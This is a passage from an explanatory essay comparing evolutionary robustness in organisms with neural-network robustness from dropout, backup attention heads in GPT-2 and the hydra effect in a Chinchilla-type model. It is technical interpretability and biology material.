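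The treatments differed in population size. In 22 small populations, the researchers tested one mutant per generation and kept it if it worked. In the large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation and kept all the working ones. At the end, 50 per cent of new random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39 per cent from the small ones. Proteins from the large population were also more stable. This helps explain the difference physically, because a stable protein can tolerate more damage before it unfolds.

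Bloom and colleagues ran only one large population, but theory predicts that large populations evolve in nearly the same way each time, so this is still strong evidence that population size alone can produce robustness. They estimate that population size times mutation rate is about 10 to 100 for a typical bacterial protein and probably much higher in many viruses, which suggests that the process should operate in both. In humans and other multicellular organisms, the product is probably too small.

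Whether this counts as adaptive robustness depends partly on the definition. Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, derive a similar tendency from a general model of reproduction, variation and selection. They coin the word "enaptation" for this tendency, which they argue is intrinsic to evolution and involves no explicit selection for robustness. By Sober's distinction, however, tolerance of mutation is selected for here. Lineages in well-connected regions grow faster because fewer of their members die of mutations, and this advantage would disappear if mutation stopped. That fits the definition of adaptive robustness, even though no gene evolved specifically to provide it.

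### Survival of the flattest

The robust genotypes discussed so far competed with others that were equally fit. At high mutation rates, robust genotypes can also beat ones that reproduce faster. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) illustrates this with two strains in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One in ten mutations is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 per cent of A's offspring survive and 60 per cent of B's do, which gives B an advantage of about 9 per cent. If all offspring carry a mutation, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent, so B grows twice as fast. B would then win even if A produced 1.5 times as many offspring, whereas at the lower mutation rate A would win by producing that many.

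Biologists call this survival of the flattest. A fast but fragile genotype sits on a high, narrow fitness peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while a slower, robust genotype sits on a lower, broader peak. Machine-learning researchers make a related argument about flat minima, where small changes to a network's parameters barely raise the loss.

Wilke and Adami describe how the digital-organism experiment cited by de Visser and colleagues tested this idea directly. The organisms were self-copying computer programs. Each of 40 strains had evolved at both a low and a high mutation rate, which gave 40 pairs. The researchers chose the 12 pairs with the largest difference in replication speed and made the two members of each pair compete. Without mutations, the low-rate strain was always at least 50 per cent faster, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. The low-rate strain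 won every competition at low mutation rates, but at high mutation rates it always lost and died out.

Choosing the most unequal pairs made the test demanding, because the robust strains started with the largest disadvantage in replication speed. These strains replicated much more slowly and gained only protection against mutation, so their robustness is unlikely to be a by-product. Wilke and Adami do not know exactly how the programs became robust. The programs did not need extra code, since robustness increased even when genome length was fixed. Their instructions seem to have evolved into a more fault-tolerant form, which can include some redundancy and the loss of highly optimized functions.

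### Viruses that share a cell

RNA viruses are the obvious natural test because they form large populations and acquire roughly one mutation per genome per generation. In 2003, Wilke and Adami found no clear experimental evidence that viruses had evolved robustness in this way. In the most frequently cited experiment, one strain of vesicular stomatitis virus could take over a population if it began as a tenth of it, but not if it began as a thousandth. Robustness in the established population might have kept the rarer strain from spreading, but the strain could also have died out by chance, or its success might have depended on how common it was.

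Lenski and colleagues describe a later experiment that varied how many viruses infected each cell. When several viruses share a cell, a virus with a broken gene can use proteins made by the others, so mutations do less harm and robustness is less useful. Viruses that evolved with frequent co-infection lost robustness, as expected if robustness is an adaptation.

Co-infection created redundancy by supplying spare copies of every gene, and individual genomes became less robust. However, Rao and Leibler caution that the difference in average growth rate between the two groups of viruses was smaller than one standard deviation of the measurements. The direction of the result supports the adaptive account, but the experiment is only weak evidence of the effect's size.

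### Bacteria and yeast that did not become more robust

Bacteria adapting to a constant laboratory environment should be good candidates for adaptive robustness. De Visser and colleagues mention Lenski's long-running *E. coli* populations as one of the rare cases in which buffers of overall fitness might spread. But in *Epistasis Between New Mutations and Genetic Background*, Elena and Lenski (2001) found that 12 insertion mutations did no less harm in bacteria that had evolved for 10,000 generations than in their ancestor. Each mutant competed against an otherwise identical strain without the mutation. Three of the 12 had significantly different effects in the ancestral and evolved bacteria, but overall a mutation that was harmful in one tended to be similarly harmful in the other.

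The simplest interpretation is that robustness did not evolve, and the calculation above suggests why. Suppose that harmful mutations arise in 1 of every 1,000 cells per generation. Even a perfect buffer against them would need about 9,000 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, nearly the whole experiment. A partial buffer would have an even smaller advantage, because these bacteria reproduce clonally. The null result is evidence against the idea that long adaptation generally makes organisms robust, but it is therefore not evidence against the theory of adaptive robustness.

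The alternative reading, that the bacteria became robust only to other kinds of mutation, is plausible. The stability that protected the P450 enzymes helps a protein survive a changed letter in its gene, but not the destruction of the gene by a large piece of inserted DNA. An experiment with insertions could easily miss that form of robustness. But insertions are the better test for studying why organisms survive the loss of a whole gene, and the experiment showed no sign that this tolerance had increased. With only 12 mutations, it could still have missed a modest change.

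In a larger experiment, yeast became worse at buffering mutations as it evolved. The review *Epistasis and evolution* reports that 91 mostly harmful insertions became more harmful, on average, over 10,000 generations in one laboratory environment. Fewer mutations followed this pattern in another environment. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* attributes the trend mainly to interactions between the insertions and the beneficial mutations that had spread as the yeast adapted, although harmless or slightly harmful mutations that spread alongside them may also have contributed.

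The loss of robustness in yeast makes sense if selection at a low mutation rate mostly favours fast reproduction. Lenski and colleagues argue that such populations tend to evolve towards high fitness peaks even where mutations would sharply reduce fitness, because few offspring carry those mutations. Adaptation can then improve an organism's normal performance while making it more vulnerable to mutations.

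### Looking for past selection in yeast genes

Other researchers have looked for signs of past selection in living species. Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, studied the activity of more than 5,000 yeast genes and counted a gene as robust if its activity varied little. They measured environmental robustness by comparing each gene's activity across 35 environments. They measured genetic robustness by comparing it across 167 strains that each lacked a different gene, and across 30 wild strains from vineyards.

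The test by Proulx and colleagues relies on the severity of mutations cancelling out while the severity of environmental disturbances does not. Selection for environmental robustness should therefore be strongest in the genes that matter most to fitness, and selection for genetic robustness in the genes that can buffer mutations in many others. They expected these buffering genes to be the ones whose proteins are central in the protein interaction network. If genetic robustness were only a side effect of environmental robustness, it should show no separate pattern.

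Proulx and colleagues found support for both explanations. Genes that were robust to the environment also tended to be robust to knockouts elsewhere in the genome, with a rank correlation of 0.26, as congruence predicts. But the two measures of genetic robustness remained correlated, at about 0.15, after the researchers controlled for environmental robustness. Genes whose proteins interact with more other proteins also tended to have higher genetic robustness. That correlation was 0.097 for knockouts and 0.11 for wild strains, compared with 0.037 for environmental robustness. The researchers concluded that direct selection had played a role.

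These correlations are small, although the large sample makes them highly significant. A rank correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The statistical control for environmental robustness is also incomplete. Yeast evolved in many more conditions than the 35 in the data, so some of the remaining genetic robustness could be a side effect of coping with unmeasured conditions.

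The pattern does not fully match the prediction either. Even after the control for environmental robustness, genetic robustness was higher in genes essential for survival and in genes where selection had removed more protein-changing mutations. Simple theory predicts that selection for genetic robustness should not depend on a gene's importance in this way. Central genes may also have steadier activity because of how cells regulate them. The study did not measure whether central genes protect their neighbours from mutations, which is the benefit selection would have had to act on.

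### Is *E. coli*'s metabolism unusually robust?

In *Adaptive Genetic Robustness of Escherichia coli Metabolic Fluxes*, Ho and Zhang (2016) argue that robustness in bacterial metabolism evolved because natural selection favoured it. A flux is the rate at which a chemical reaction runs. By Hermisson and Wagner's test, their claim holds only if *E. coli*'s metabolic network is more robust than other networks that would serve the bacterium equally well.

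In earlier simulations, reported in *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks*, Matias Rodrigues and Wagner (2009) explored many possible metabolic networks that could sustain life on the same foods. Two such networks typically differed in most of their reactions and shared few essential ones, yet *E. coli*'s robustness to mutation appeared typical of networks with the same abilities.

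*Genotype networks in metabolic reaction spaces* gives another reason for doubt. It compares *E. coli* with random samples of 1,000 viable networks, each with the same number of reactions, 831. These random networks varied very little in robustness. If almost every viable network of that size is about equally robust, there are few networks with greater robustness for selection to favour, however large the population.

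These simulations do not directly contradict Ho and Zhang, whose claim concerns the rates of individual reactions. Matias Rodrigues and Wagner asked whether a network could still support life after a mutation. A cell might keep growing after losing an enzyme even though many of its reactions speed up or slow down, so selection could have made particular reaction rates steadier without making the cell more likely to survive a deletion. For survival, which is what most knockout experiments measure, the simulations support an intrinsic explanation.

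## Dropout: training that rewards tolerance of missing parts

Natural selection rarely preserves a spare gene merely as a backup, because any particular gene seldom breaks. Dropout makes losses frequent by setting randomly chosen units to zero, often half of them, at every training step. It is the clearest case in which training selects for robustness to component loss.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, not to make networks tolerate missing parts. A network overfits when it fits accidents of its training data and so does worse on new data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best comparable network had made 160 errors. Dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of the weights cut this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the image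 pixels cut it to about 110. The aim of reducing overfitting does not affect whether the tolerance counts as selected for, which depends on what changed the parameters during training.

### How dropout works

For each training example, dropout keeps or drops every unit independently at random. A dropped unit outputs zero, and the training step adjusts only the smaller network that remains. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these smaller networks, all sharing the same weights, and training lowers their average loss. Even a network with 20 units contains about a million of them, so most get very little training of their own, if any.

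With half of its units missing, a layer would pass on only about half of its usual signal. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes two equivalent corrections. One shrinks the weights after training. The other divides each surviving unit's output by the unit's probability of being kept, so at a drop rate of 0.5 the surviving outputs are doubled during training. The finished network then uses every unit, without doubling.

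### Why dropout spreads the work

Linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, allows an exact calculation. Suppose that training drops each input with probability q and divides the survivors by 1 − q. This multiplies each input by a random number that is either 0 or 1/(1 − q). The multiplier has an average of 1 and a variance of q/(1 − q). The average squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so for a target y

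average loss = (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − …)² + q/(1 − q) × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalizes squared weights, more strongly at higher drop rates. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same result in matrix form. Statisticians call regression with such a penalty ridge regression. Because the weights are squared, one large weight incurs a larger penalty than two small ones with the same total.

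Now take two inputs that are always identical, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target equal to either of them. At a drop rate of 0.5 the factor q/(1 − q) is 1, and averaging over the data gives

average loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²

A single unit does best with a weight of 1/2, which gives an average loss of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Two units do best with a weight of 1/3 each, which gives 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. Dropout therefore rewards the network for using the second unit, even though that unit carries no new information. Without dropout, every pair of weights that sums to 1 is equally good, including 1 and 0.

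| Weights | Average loss under dropout | Error of the intact model | Error after ablating the first unit | Error after ablating the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the dropout solution, the intact model outputs only 2/3 of the target, which gives an error of 1/9. This solution is also not the best one for ordinary ablation. During training, the surviving unit's output is doubled and supplies 2/3 of the target, but after ablation it is not doubled and supplies only 1/3. A split of 1/2 each would give a lower error with or without the ablation. Dropout reliably prevents the worst case, in which everything depends on one unit, but it fits the network to the particular disturbance used in training.

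Dropout adds less error to the intact network when the network has more units. With n identical inputs, the best weight is 1/(n + 1) each, and the error with every input present is 1/(n + 1)², so nine inputs reduce it to 1/100. Srivastava and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST. When training kept only 10 per cent of the hidden units, the network misclassified 2.7 per cent of test images, but the error fell to 1.7 per cent when they enlarged the network to compensate for the missing units. They recommend dividing the best layer size for ordinary training by the probability of keeping a unit, which doubles the layer at a drop rate of 0.5.

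In this model, dropout produces redundancy but not self-repair, because neither unit changes its output when the other is removed. A backup that stays inactive until it is needed requires a later component that responds to the loss, and a weighted sum has no such component.

Training can also produce the same weights without any missing inputs, if the penalty is added directly to the ordinary loss. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that, for linear regression, other ways of adding noise to the inputs also reduce to ridge regression. Robustness may therefore be adaptive in one model and congruent or intrinsic in another with the same weights, and only the training record distinguishes the two.

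The linear result carries over only partly to other models. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the dropout penalty stays finite as a single weight grows without limit, whereas ridge regression's penalty would become infinite. Dropout can thus leave a model heavily dependent on one input. For deep networks, Srivastava and colleagues have no exact formula for the penalty.

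### The comparison with sex

Hinton and colleagues ended their 2012 paper by comparing dropout to sexual reproduction, and two years later Srivastava and colleagues presented the comparison as a motivation for the method. The comparison draws on mixability, a theory by Livnat and colleagues. A clonal organism passes on a set of genes that already work well together, whereas sex breaks up such sets. According to *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, selection in a sexual population therefore favours versions of genes that work well with many different other genes over those that belong to the single best combination.

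Dropout puts similar pressure on hidden units. Suppose a unit is useful only alongside four particular others. If training drops half the units at random, those four are all present for only about 1 example in 16. A unit that is useful alone, or with any of several partners, lowers the average loss more.

But sex normally replaces one version of a gene with another, whereas dropout removes a unit without replacing it. Mixability therefore directly explains tolerance of unfamiliar partners, but it explains tolerance of missing ones only as a possible side effect.

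Models of evolution give some support for that side effect. *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* (Klug, Park and Krug, 2019) found that recombination greatly strengthens the tendency of populations to settle among robust genotypes. *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* reports that, in simulations of genes that regulate one another, recombining populations consistently evolved networks whose gene activity changed less under mutation, whatever the mutation rate. But *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness* reports that sex had little effect in a model of a fruit-fly gene network when each organism carried only one copy of every gene, although the populations may have been too small or the runs too short to show an effect. These models concern mutations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about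 losing a whole gene.

### Testing networks with parts missing

The most direct tests of whether dropping components during training helps a network tolerate losing them later were done between 2018 and 2020, when dropout was still routine. They used models that are small by current standards.

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped whole transformer layers, a method called LayerDrop. They adapted it from stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues devised in 2016 to speed up training of very deep image networks. Fan and colleagues trained a 16-layer language model with a drop rate of 0.2, then deleted every other layer. The remaining eight layers reached a perplexity of 20.78 on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Further training improved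 this only to 20.56. Models pruned this way did better than shallow models trained from scratch, while pruning a model trained without LayerDrop gave poor results.

LayerDrop also improved the intact model, lowering its perplexity on the test text from 18.7 to 18.3. The training text was small enough for overfitting to be a problem, and the benefit of reducing it evidently outweighed the drawback shown in the linear example.

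Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, did the same with attention heads in a translation model. In each layer, they identified the head whose removal most reduced the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Among the heads that attend to the source sentence while the model generates its translation, removing the most important one lowered the score by an average of 1.05 points after ordinary training, 0.79 after training with head dropping at a constant rate, and 0.70 when the rate followed a schedule. Head dropping also made the model more robust to pruning many heads at once.

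Zhou and colleagues also lowered the rate of ordinary unit dropout in the MLP layers from 0.3 to 0.2, so the comparison was not perfectly matched. That change should, if anything, have made the model less tolerant, so it probably does not explain the improvement. The model with more unit dropout was harmed more by losing a head, which suggests that unit dropout is a poor substitute for head dropping.

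Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how far dropout's protection extends. They trained small networks on MNIST with drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the correct labels or randomly shuffled ones, which a network can learn only by memorizing. They then set a growing share of the units to zero. Accuracy on the training data hardly fell in either group until that share reached the drop rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on correct labels were much less sensitive.

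Morcos and colleagues had predicted this pattern for memorizing networks. Copying information to several units can protect such a network, but training rewards only enough copies to survive the drop rate. In the networks trained on shuffled labels, tolerance therefore followed the amount of damage in training, as expected if it was selected for. With correct labels, all three drop rates gave similar tolerance, so much of it probably had another source. The experiment cannot show how much dropout contributed because it did not include a matching network trained without dropout.

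In a separate experiment that did have a control, Morcos and colleagues trained image networks with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity by its average and spread over a group of examples. The networks trained with it were substantially more robust to ablation. Batch normalization does not remove anything, so a method can evidently increase tolerance of component loss without exposing the network to that loss.

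Protection also depends on which components are lost together. Fan and colleagues could remove every other layer with little harm, but removing a block of consecutive layers did much more damage, especially the first or last half of the model. This may be because such losses were rare in training. At a drop rate of 0.2, a particular layer is missing in one training step in five, but a particular block of eight is missing in only about one in 390,000. Fan and colleagues argue instead that the remaining layers cannot take over the processing of the input or the final conversion to words. Under either explanation, training with missing layers did not make the model tolerant of missing layers in general, although higher drop rates did help it withstand heavy pruning.

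### Does dropout create copies?

Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to produce layers whose units do different things but can jointly tolerate the loss of some of them, rather than layers of identical copies. They compare copying to sending every symbol of a message several times over a noisy line, which works but wastes capacity. A good error-correcting code protects the message using less capacity by spreading it over many symbols. The two-unit example could not show this because its inputs were identical, which left copying as the only option.

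Later measurements suggest that dropout increases overlap, at least in some networks. In *Stochastic Attention Head Removal*, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) trained speech-recognition models with and without random removal of attention heads, keeping ordinary dropout at 0.1 in both. In one comparison, the attention patterns of different heads were more similar with random removal. This does not prove that the heads were interchangeable, since two heads can attend to the same place and extract different information. Across three pairs of runs on telephone speech, removing about one head in eight during training reduced the average word error rate from 9.1 to 8.7 per cent on one test set and from 18.1 to 17.0 per cent on another. Those tests kept every head, so they do not show whether the models would have tolerated losing some.

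Two newer studies measure the effect more directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares image networks trained at different drop rates, with eight runs per setting. In VGG-13, an older design, dropout made the components more redundant, with more of them representing similar concepts. It had little effect on two ResNets. ResNets, like transformers, add each block's output to a running sum, so the VGG-13 result is a weak guide to language models.

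*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examines how dropout affects a network's capacity. Its small networks learned three tasks at once, each of which was to decide whether four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. As the drop rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features the networks represented fell by up to half, more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that each feature takes up several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. The effect of width fits that explanation and agrees with the linear example, where extra units made robustness easier to achieve. However, the experiment counted features and did not directly test whether each one had several copies. A network might also lose features simply because heavy dropout makes them harder to learn.

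### Language models trained with and without dropout

The most relevant recent comparison uses language models that differ only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predicts the next token. The models saw their training text only once, with drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

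Models trained without dropout predicted text better. The Pythia models also did better at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and BERT did better at answering questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was also worse than not using it. A model that sees each text once has little opportunity to overfit, so dropout hinders its training without much benefit. Srivastava and colleagues had already found on MNIST that the benefit of dropout first grows with the amount of training data and then declines. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-2 used a drop rate of 0.1, while the developers of more recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout.

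Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. MEND, an editing method that alters the model's weights using a transformed version of the gradient, succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which an edit must change together. That would be the kind of redundancy the linear model predicts, but the evidence is indirect. A second method, ReFT, which edits the model's internal representations instead of its weights, worked equally well with and without dropout. Liu and colleagues did not remove any components to see whether the supposed copies preserved the fact.

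In these comparisons, Fan, Zhou, Morcos and their colleagues measured only performance with parts missing, which does not distinguish self-repair from redundancy. Their results therefore leave open whether dropout caused GPT-2's backup heads, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) suggests. McGrath and colleagues, however, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. To test the suggestion, a researcher would need to train GPT-2 with and without dropout and compare how the later heads in each model respond when the name movers are removed.

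## The hydra effect in models trained without dropout

Researchers first explained self-repair in language models as a result of dropout. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a model that had never lost a component during training. This is good evidence that networks can become tolerant of damage without being damaged during training. It does not show why GPT-2 has backup heads, although the DeepMind team presented it as disproof of the dropout explanation.

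### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* investigates how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the person who gets John's drink in the store example described earlier. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

The researchers first looked for the heads whose own output raised this lead the most, and found three name movers, all in late layers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mainly to the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of their weights, the attended name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

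Other kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that some name belongs there, but not which one. They expected the circuit to fail, but the lead fell by only 5 per cent. They searched the ablated model again and found other heads that now promoted the correct name. They called the eight most influential backup name movers.

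These eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the wrong name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers also chose the number eight themselves, so the boundary between backups and other heads is partly arbitrary.

*Interpretability in the Wild* hypothesizes that dropout led to GPT-2's backup heads, concluding that "the model was optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts", but calls for more work on their origin. The hypothesis was reasonable, since GPT-2 was trained with dropout. But ordinary dropout removes scattered units and almost never a whole attention head, and the translation experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that it gives little protection against losing one. Even if dropout did produce the backups, the model's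 tolerance of losing whole heads would be a side effect of tolerating much smaller losses.

The paper also notes in a footnote that training is unlikely to produce two modules that are redundant in everything they do, but that two modules may well overlap on one narrow task. A head that looks like a spare on sentences about Mary and John may have its own function elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda later found this on more general text, where the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated.

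They also took the residual stream as the name movers read it and fed it directly to the backup heads, which sit in later layers. The backups then began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers normally act on it first and cancel it. If so, the backups move names when the name movers fail because the signal is still present, and they need no separate information about the failure.

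### The backups measured again

In 2026, Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation with a single sentence template and with zeros instead of averages. As reported earlier, the lead fell slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the lead.

| Attention heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
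| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The ablation removed a contribution of 2.52 but lowered the lead by only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up for about 89 per cent of the loss. The eight documented backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so the backups supply only about half of the recovery that comes from attention heads. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name.

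The backup heads were also active in the intact model, where they gave the correct name an average of 19 per cent of their attention, compared with 3 per cent for other heads. After the ablation, their contribution to the lead tripled while the size of their output grew by only about 15 per cent, so the change was mostly in what they wrote to the residual stream.

This change was gradual, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by 25, 50, 75 and then 100 per cent, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent. This matches the mostly linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues found in other models, and it makes the word "backup" somewhat misleading.

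The backup heads' response still matters to the model's answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, while their separate effects add up to 0.67. The model still kept a lead of 1.27, although those eleven heads had contributed 3.09 to it in the intact model. Other components must also have compensated for much of that loss.

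The definition of a backup could be criticized as circular, because researchers identified these heads by what they did after the ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little to the lead. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. After the name movers were removed, the five heads increased their contribution by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.05 for similar heads from the same layers. The ability to move names was thus already visible in the intact model.

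### The Chinchilla experiment

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly remove units or layers during training. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays (baseball).

For each prompt, they first ran the intact model and calculated every layer's direct effect on the highest logit. They then ablated one layer at the final position by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. A single substitute can have an unusual effect, so they used 15 different ones. After each ablation, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer on the same token's logit and added up the changes to get the compensation. If the ablated layer had contributed 2 to the logit and the later layers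 together contributed 1.4 more than before, they would have compensated for 70 per cent of its contribution.

Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more than it had in the intact model, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. In the strict sense, the hydra effect is this kind of increase in another attention layer's importance. Later MLP layers also responded, mostly by opposing the predicted token less.

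Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Compensation tracked loss most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance, but almost all of the response to ablation there came from MLP layers. The 70 per cent figure therefore measures self-repair in general, which includes more than the hydra effect.

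The model tolerated the loss of some layers better than others. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage because later layers depend on its output, even though early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the final logit. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could compensate. For every layer beyond layer 13, the compensation was incomplete on average.

### What follows from the absence of dropout

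The argument against dropout has three steps:

1. If self-repair required dropout during training, a model trained without dropout would not show it.
2. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout.
3. The Chinchilla-type model shows self-repair.

Self-repair therefore does not require dropout. The second premise is secure, because the researchers were describing their own company's model, and they say that neither layers nor units were dropped during training. The third is also well supported, because they observed individual later layers changing their output, which would not happen in a network with mere redundancy. The substitutes added noise, but averaging over 15 of them reduced it, and the pattern held across more than a thousand prompts.

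McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that dropout was responsible for the behaviour in GPT-2, but their result shows only that the behaviour can arise without dropout. Dropout might still have produced GPT-2's backups, or strengthened backups that would have formed anyway. Ruling this out would require a copy of GPT-2 trained without dropout.

It is tempting to use the two compensation figures for this purpose. GPT-2, trained with dropout, made up for about 89 per cent of its loss, and the Chinchilla-type model made up for about 70 per cent. But the difference of 19 percentage points can't be credited to dropout, because almost everything else differed too:

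| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla-type model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 124 million parameters | About 7 billion parameters |
| Task | Choosing between two names in the sentence | Recalling a fact |
| Part ablated | Three heads in late layers | One whole layer |
| Replacement | Zeros | The layer's output on other prompts |
| Measure | Lead of one name over another | Logit of the top token |

These differences also make it uncertain whether the two studies found the same thing. McGrath and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so when attention layer 20 contributed more, they could not tell whether a backup head had become more active or a suppressing head less active. They suggest that the recurrence of self-repair across models and tasks may reflect a universal feature of such networks. It may, but similar behaviour can have different causes. A yeast cell, for example, can survive the loss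 of a gene because it has a duplicate or because its metabolism takes another route.

Even without dropout, the noise from sampling the training text may have favoured tolerance. The experiment is strong evidence that the hydra effect does not require deliberate removal of components during training. It does not rule out a congruent or intrinsic origin, or the possibility that training damages components by accident.

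Even so, the conclusion is stronger than most that biologists can reach about adaptive robustness. Mutation never stops, whereas no components were deliberately removed while the Chinchilla-type model was being trained. The nearest biological equivalent is the discovery of dominance in algae that normally carry only one copy of each gene, so that selection could rarely have favoured it.

### Evidence from other models

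Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. This helps close the gap between the two studies, because it shows that self-repair is not limited to sentences with two names, factual prompts or the removal of whole layers.

One of their models, Llama-7B, is probably a second case of self-repair without dropout. Liu and colleagues note that its developers do not report using dropout. This is weaker evidence than an explicit statement, but dropout is a standard detail to report. The GPT-2 results are not evidence of self-repair without dropout, because those models were trained with it.

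Gong and colleagues tested eight further models: three sizes of Pythia and one each from the GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The test involved induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In each model, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads and used their method to choose ten more heads that should matter once those four were gone. Removing the four and the chosen ten did between 1.9 and 22 times as much total damage as removing the four and ten random heads.

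The result held in all eight models, but it is not clear evidence of self-repair. It shows that the chosen heads matter when the four induction heads are missing, but they may have mattered just as much before. In three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads by their ablation effects in the intact model led to even more damage. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Gong and colleagues do not give the dropout settings for these models, so their results provide little evidence about dropout.

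A more direct test by Gong and colleagues also gave modest results. They removed different groups of heads from GPT-2 small and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by holding it at its original output. They then compared this with how much that head's ablation effect grew. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A head that becomes more important after a loss is therefore only slightly more likely than other heads to be repairing it.

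### The natural dropout conjecture

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled by their result, because protection against ablations that never occur in ordinary use looks like a waste of parameters. They suggested that the benefit might come during training. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component, this would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and it would help if other components could compensate. They called this a conjecture that needs further research.

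If the conjecture is right, self-repair in models trained without dropout has an adaptive origin. The accidents would also resemble mutations more closely than dropout does. A component broken by a bad update stays broken until later updates repair it, much as a lineage keeps a harmful mutation until another mutation reverses it. Dropout leaves a unit's parameters intact, and the unit is available again at the next step.

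However, tolerance does not evolve just because it would be useful. A single network does not compete with others, and each update depends only on the current loss. Once a broken component has recovered, the ordinary loss does not favor keeping a backup for the next failure.

The two-component network described earlier shows the problem. Its outputs, a and b, should add up to 1, and training always changes both by the same amount. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, and a bad update sets a to 0. Training then raises both outputs by 0.45, which brings a to 0.45 and b to 0.55. Removing either component now leaves about half of the output, so the accident has made the network more robust. But if b breaks next, the network recovers with a at 0.725 and b at 0.275, and some of that robustness disappears.

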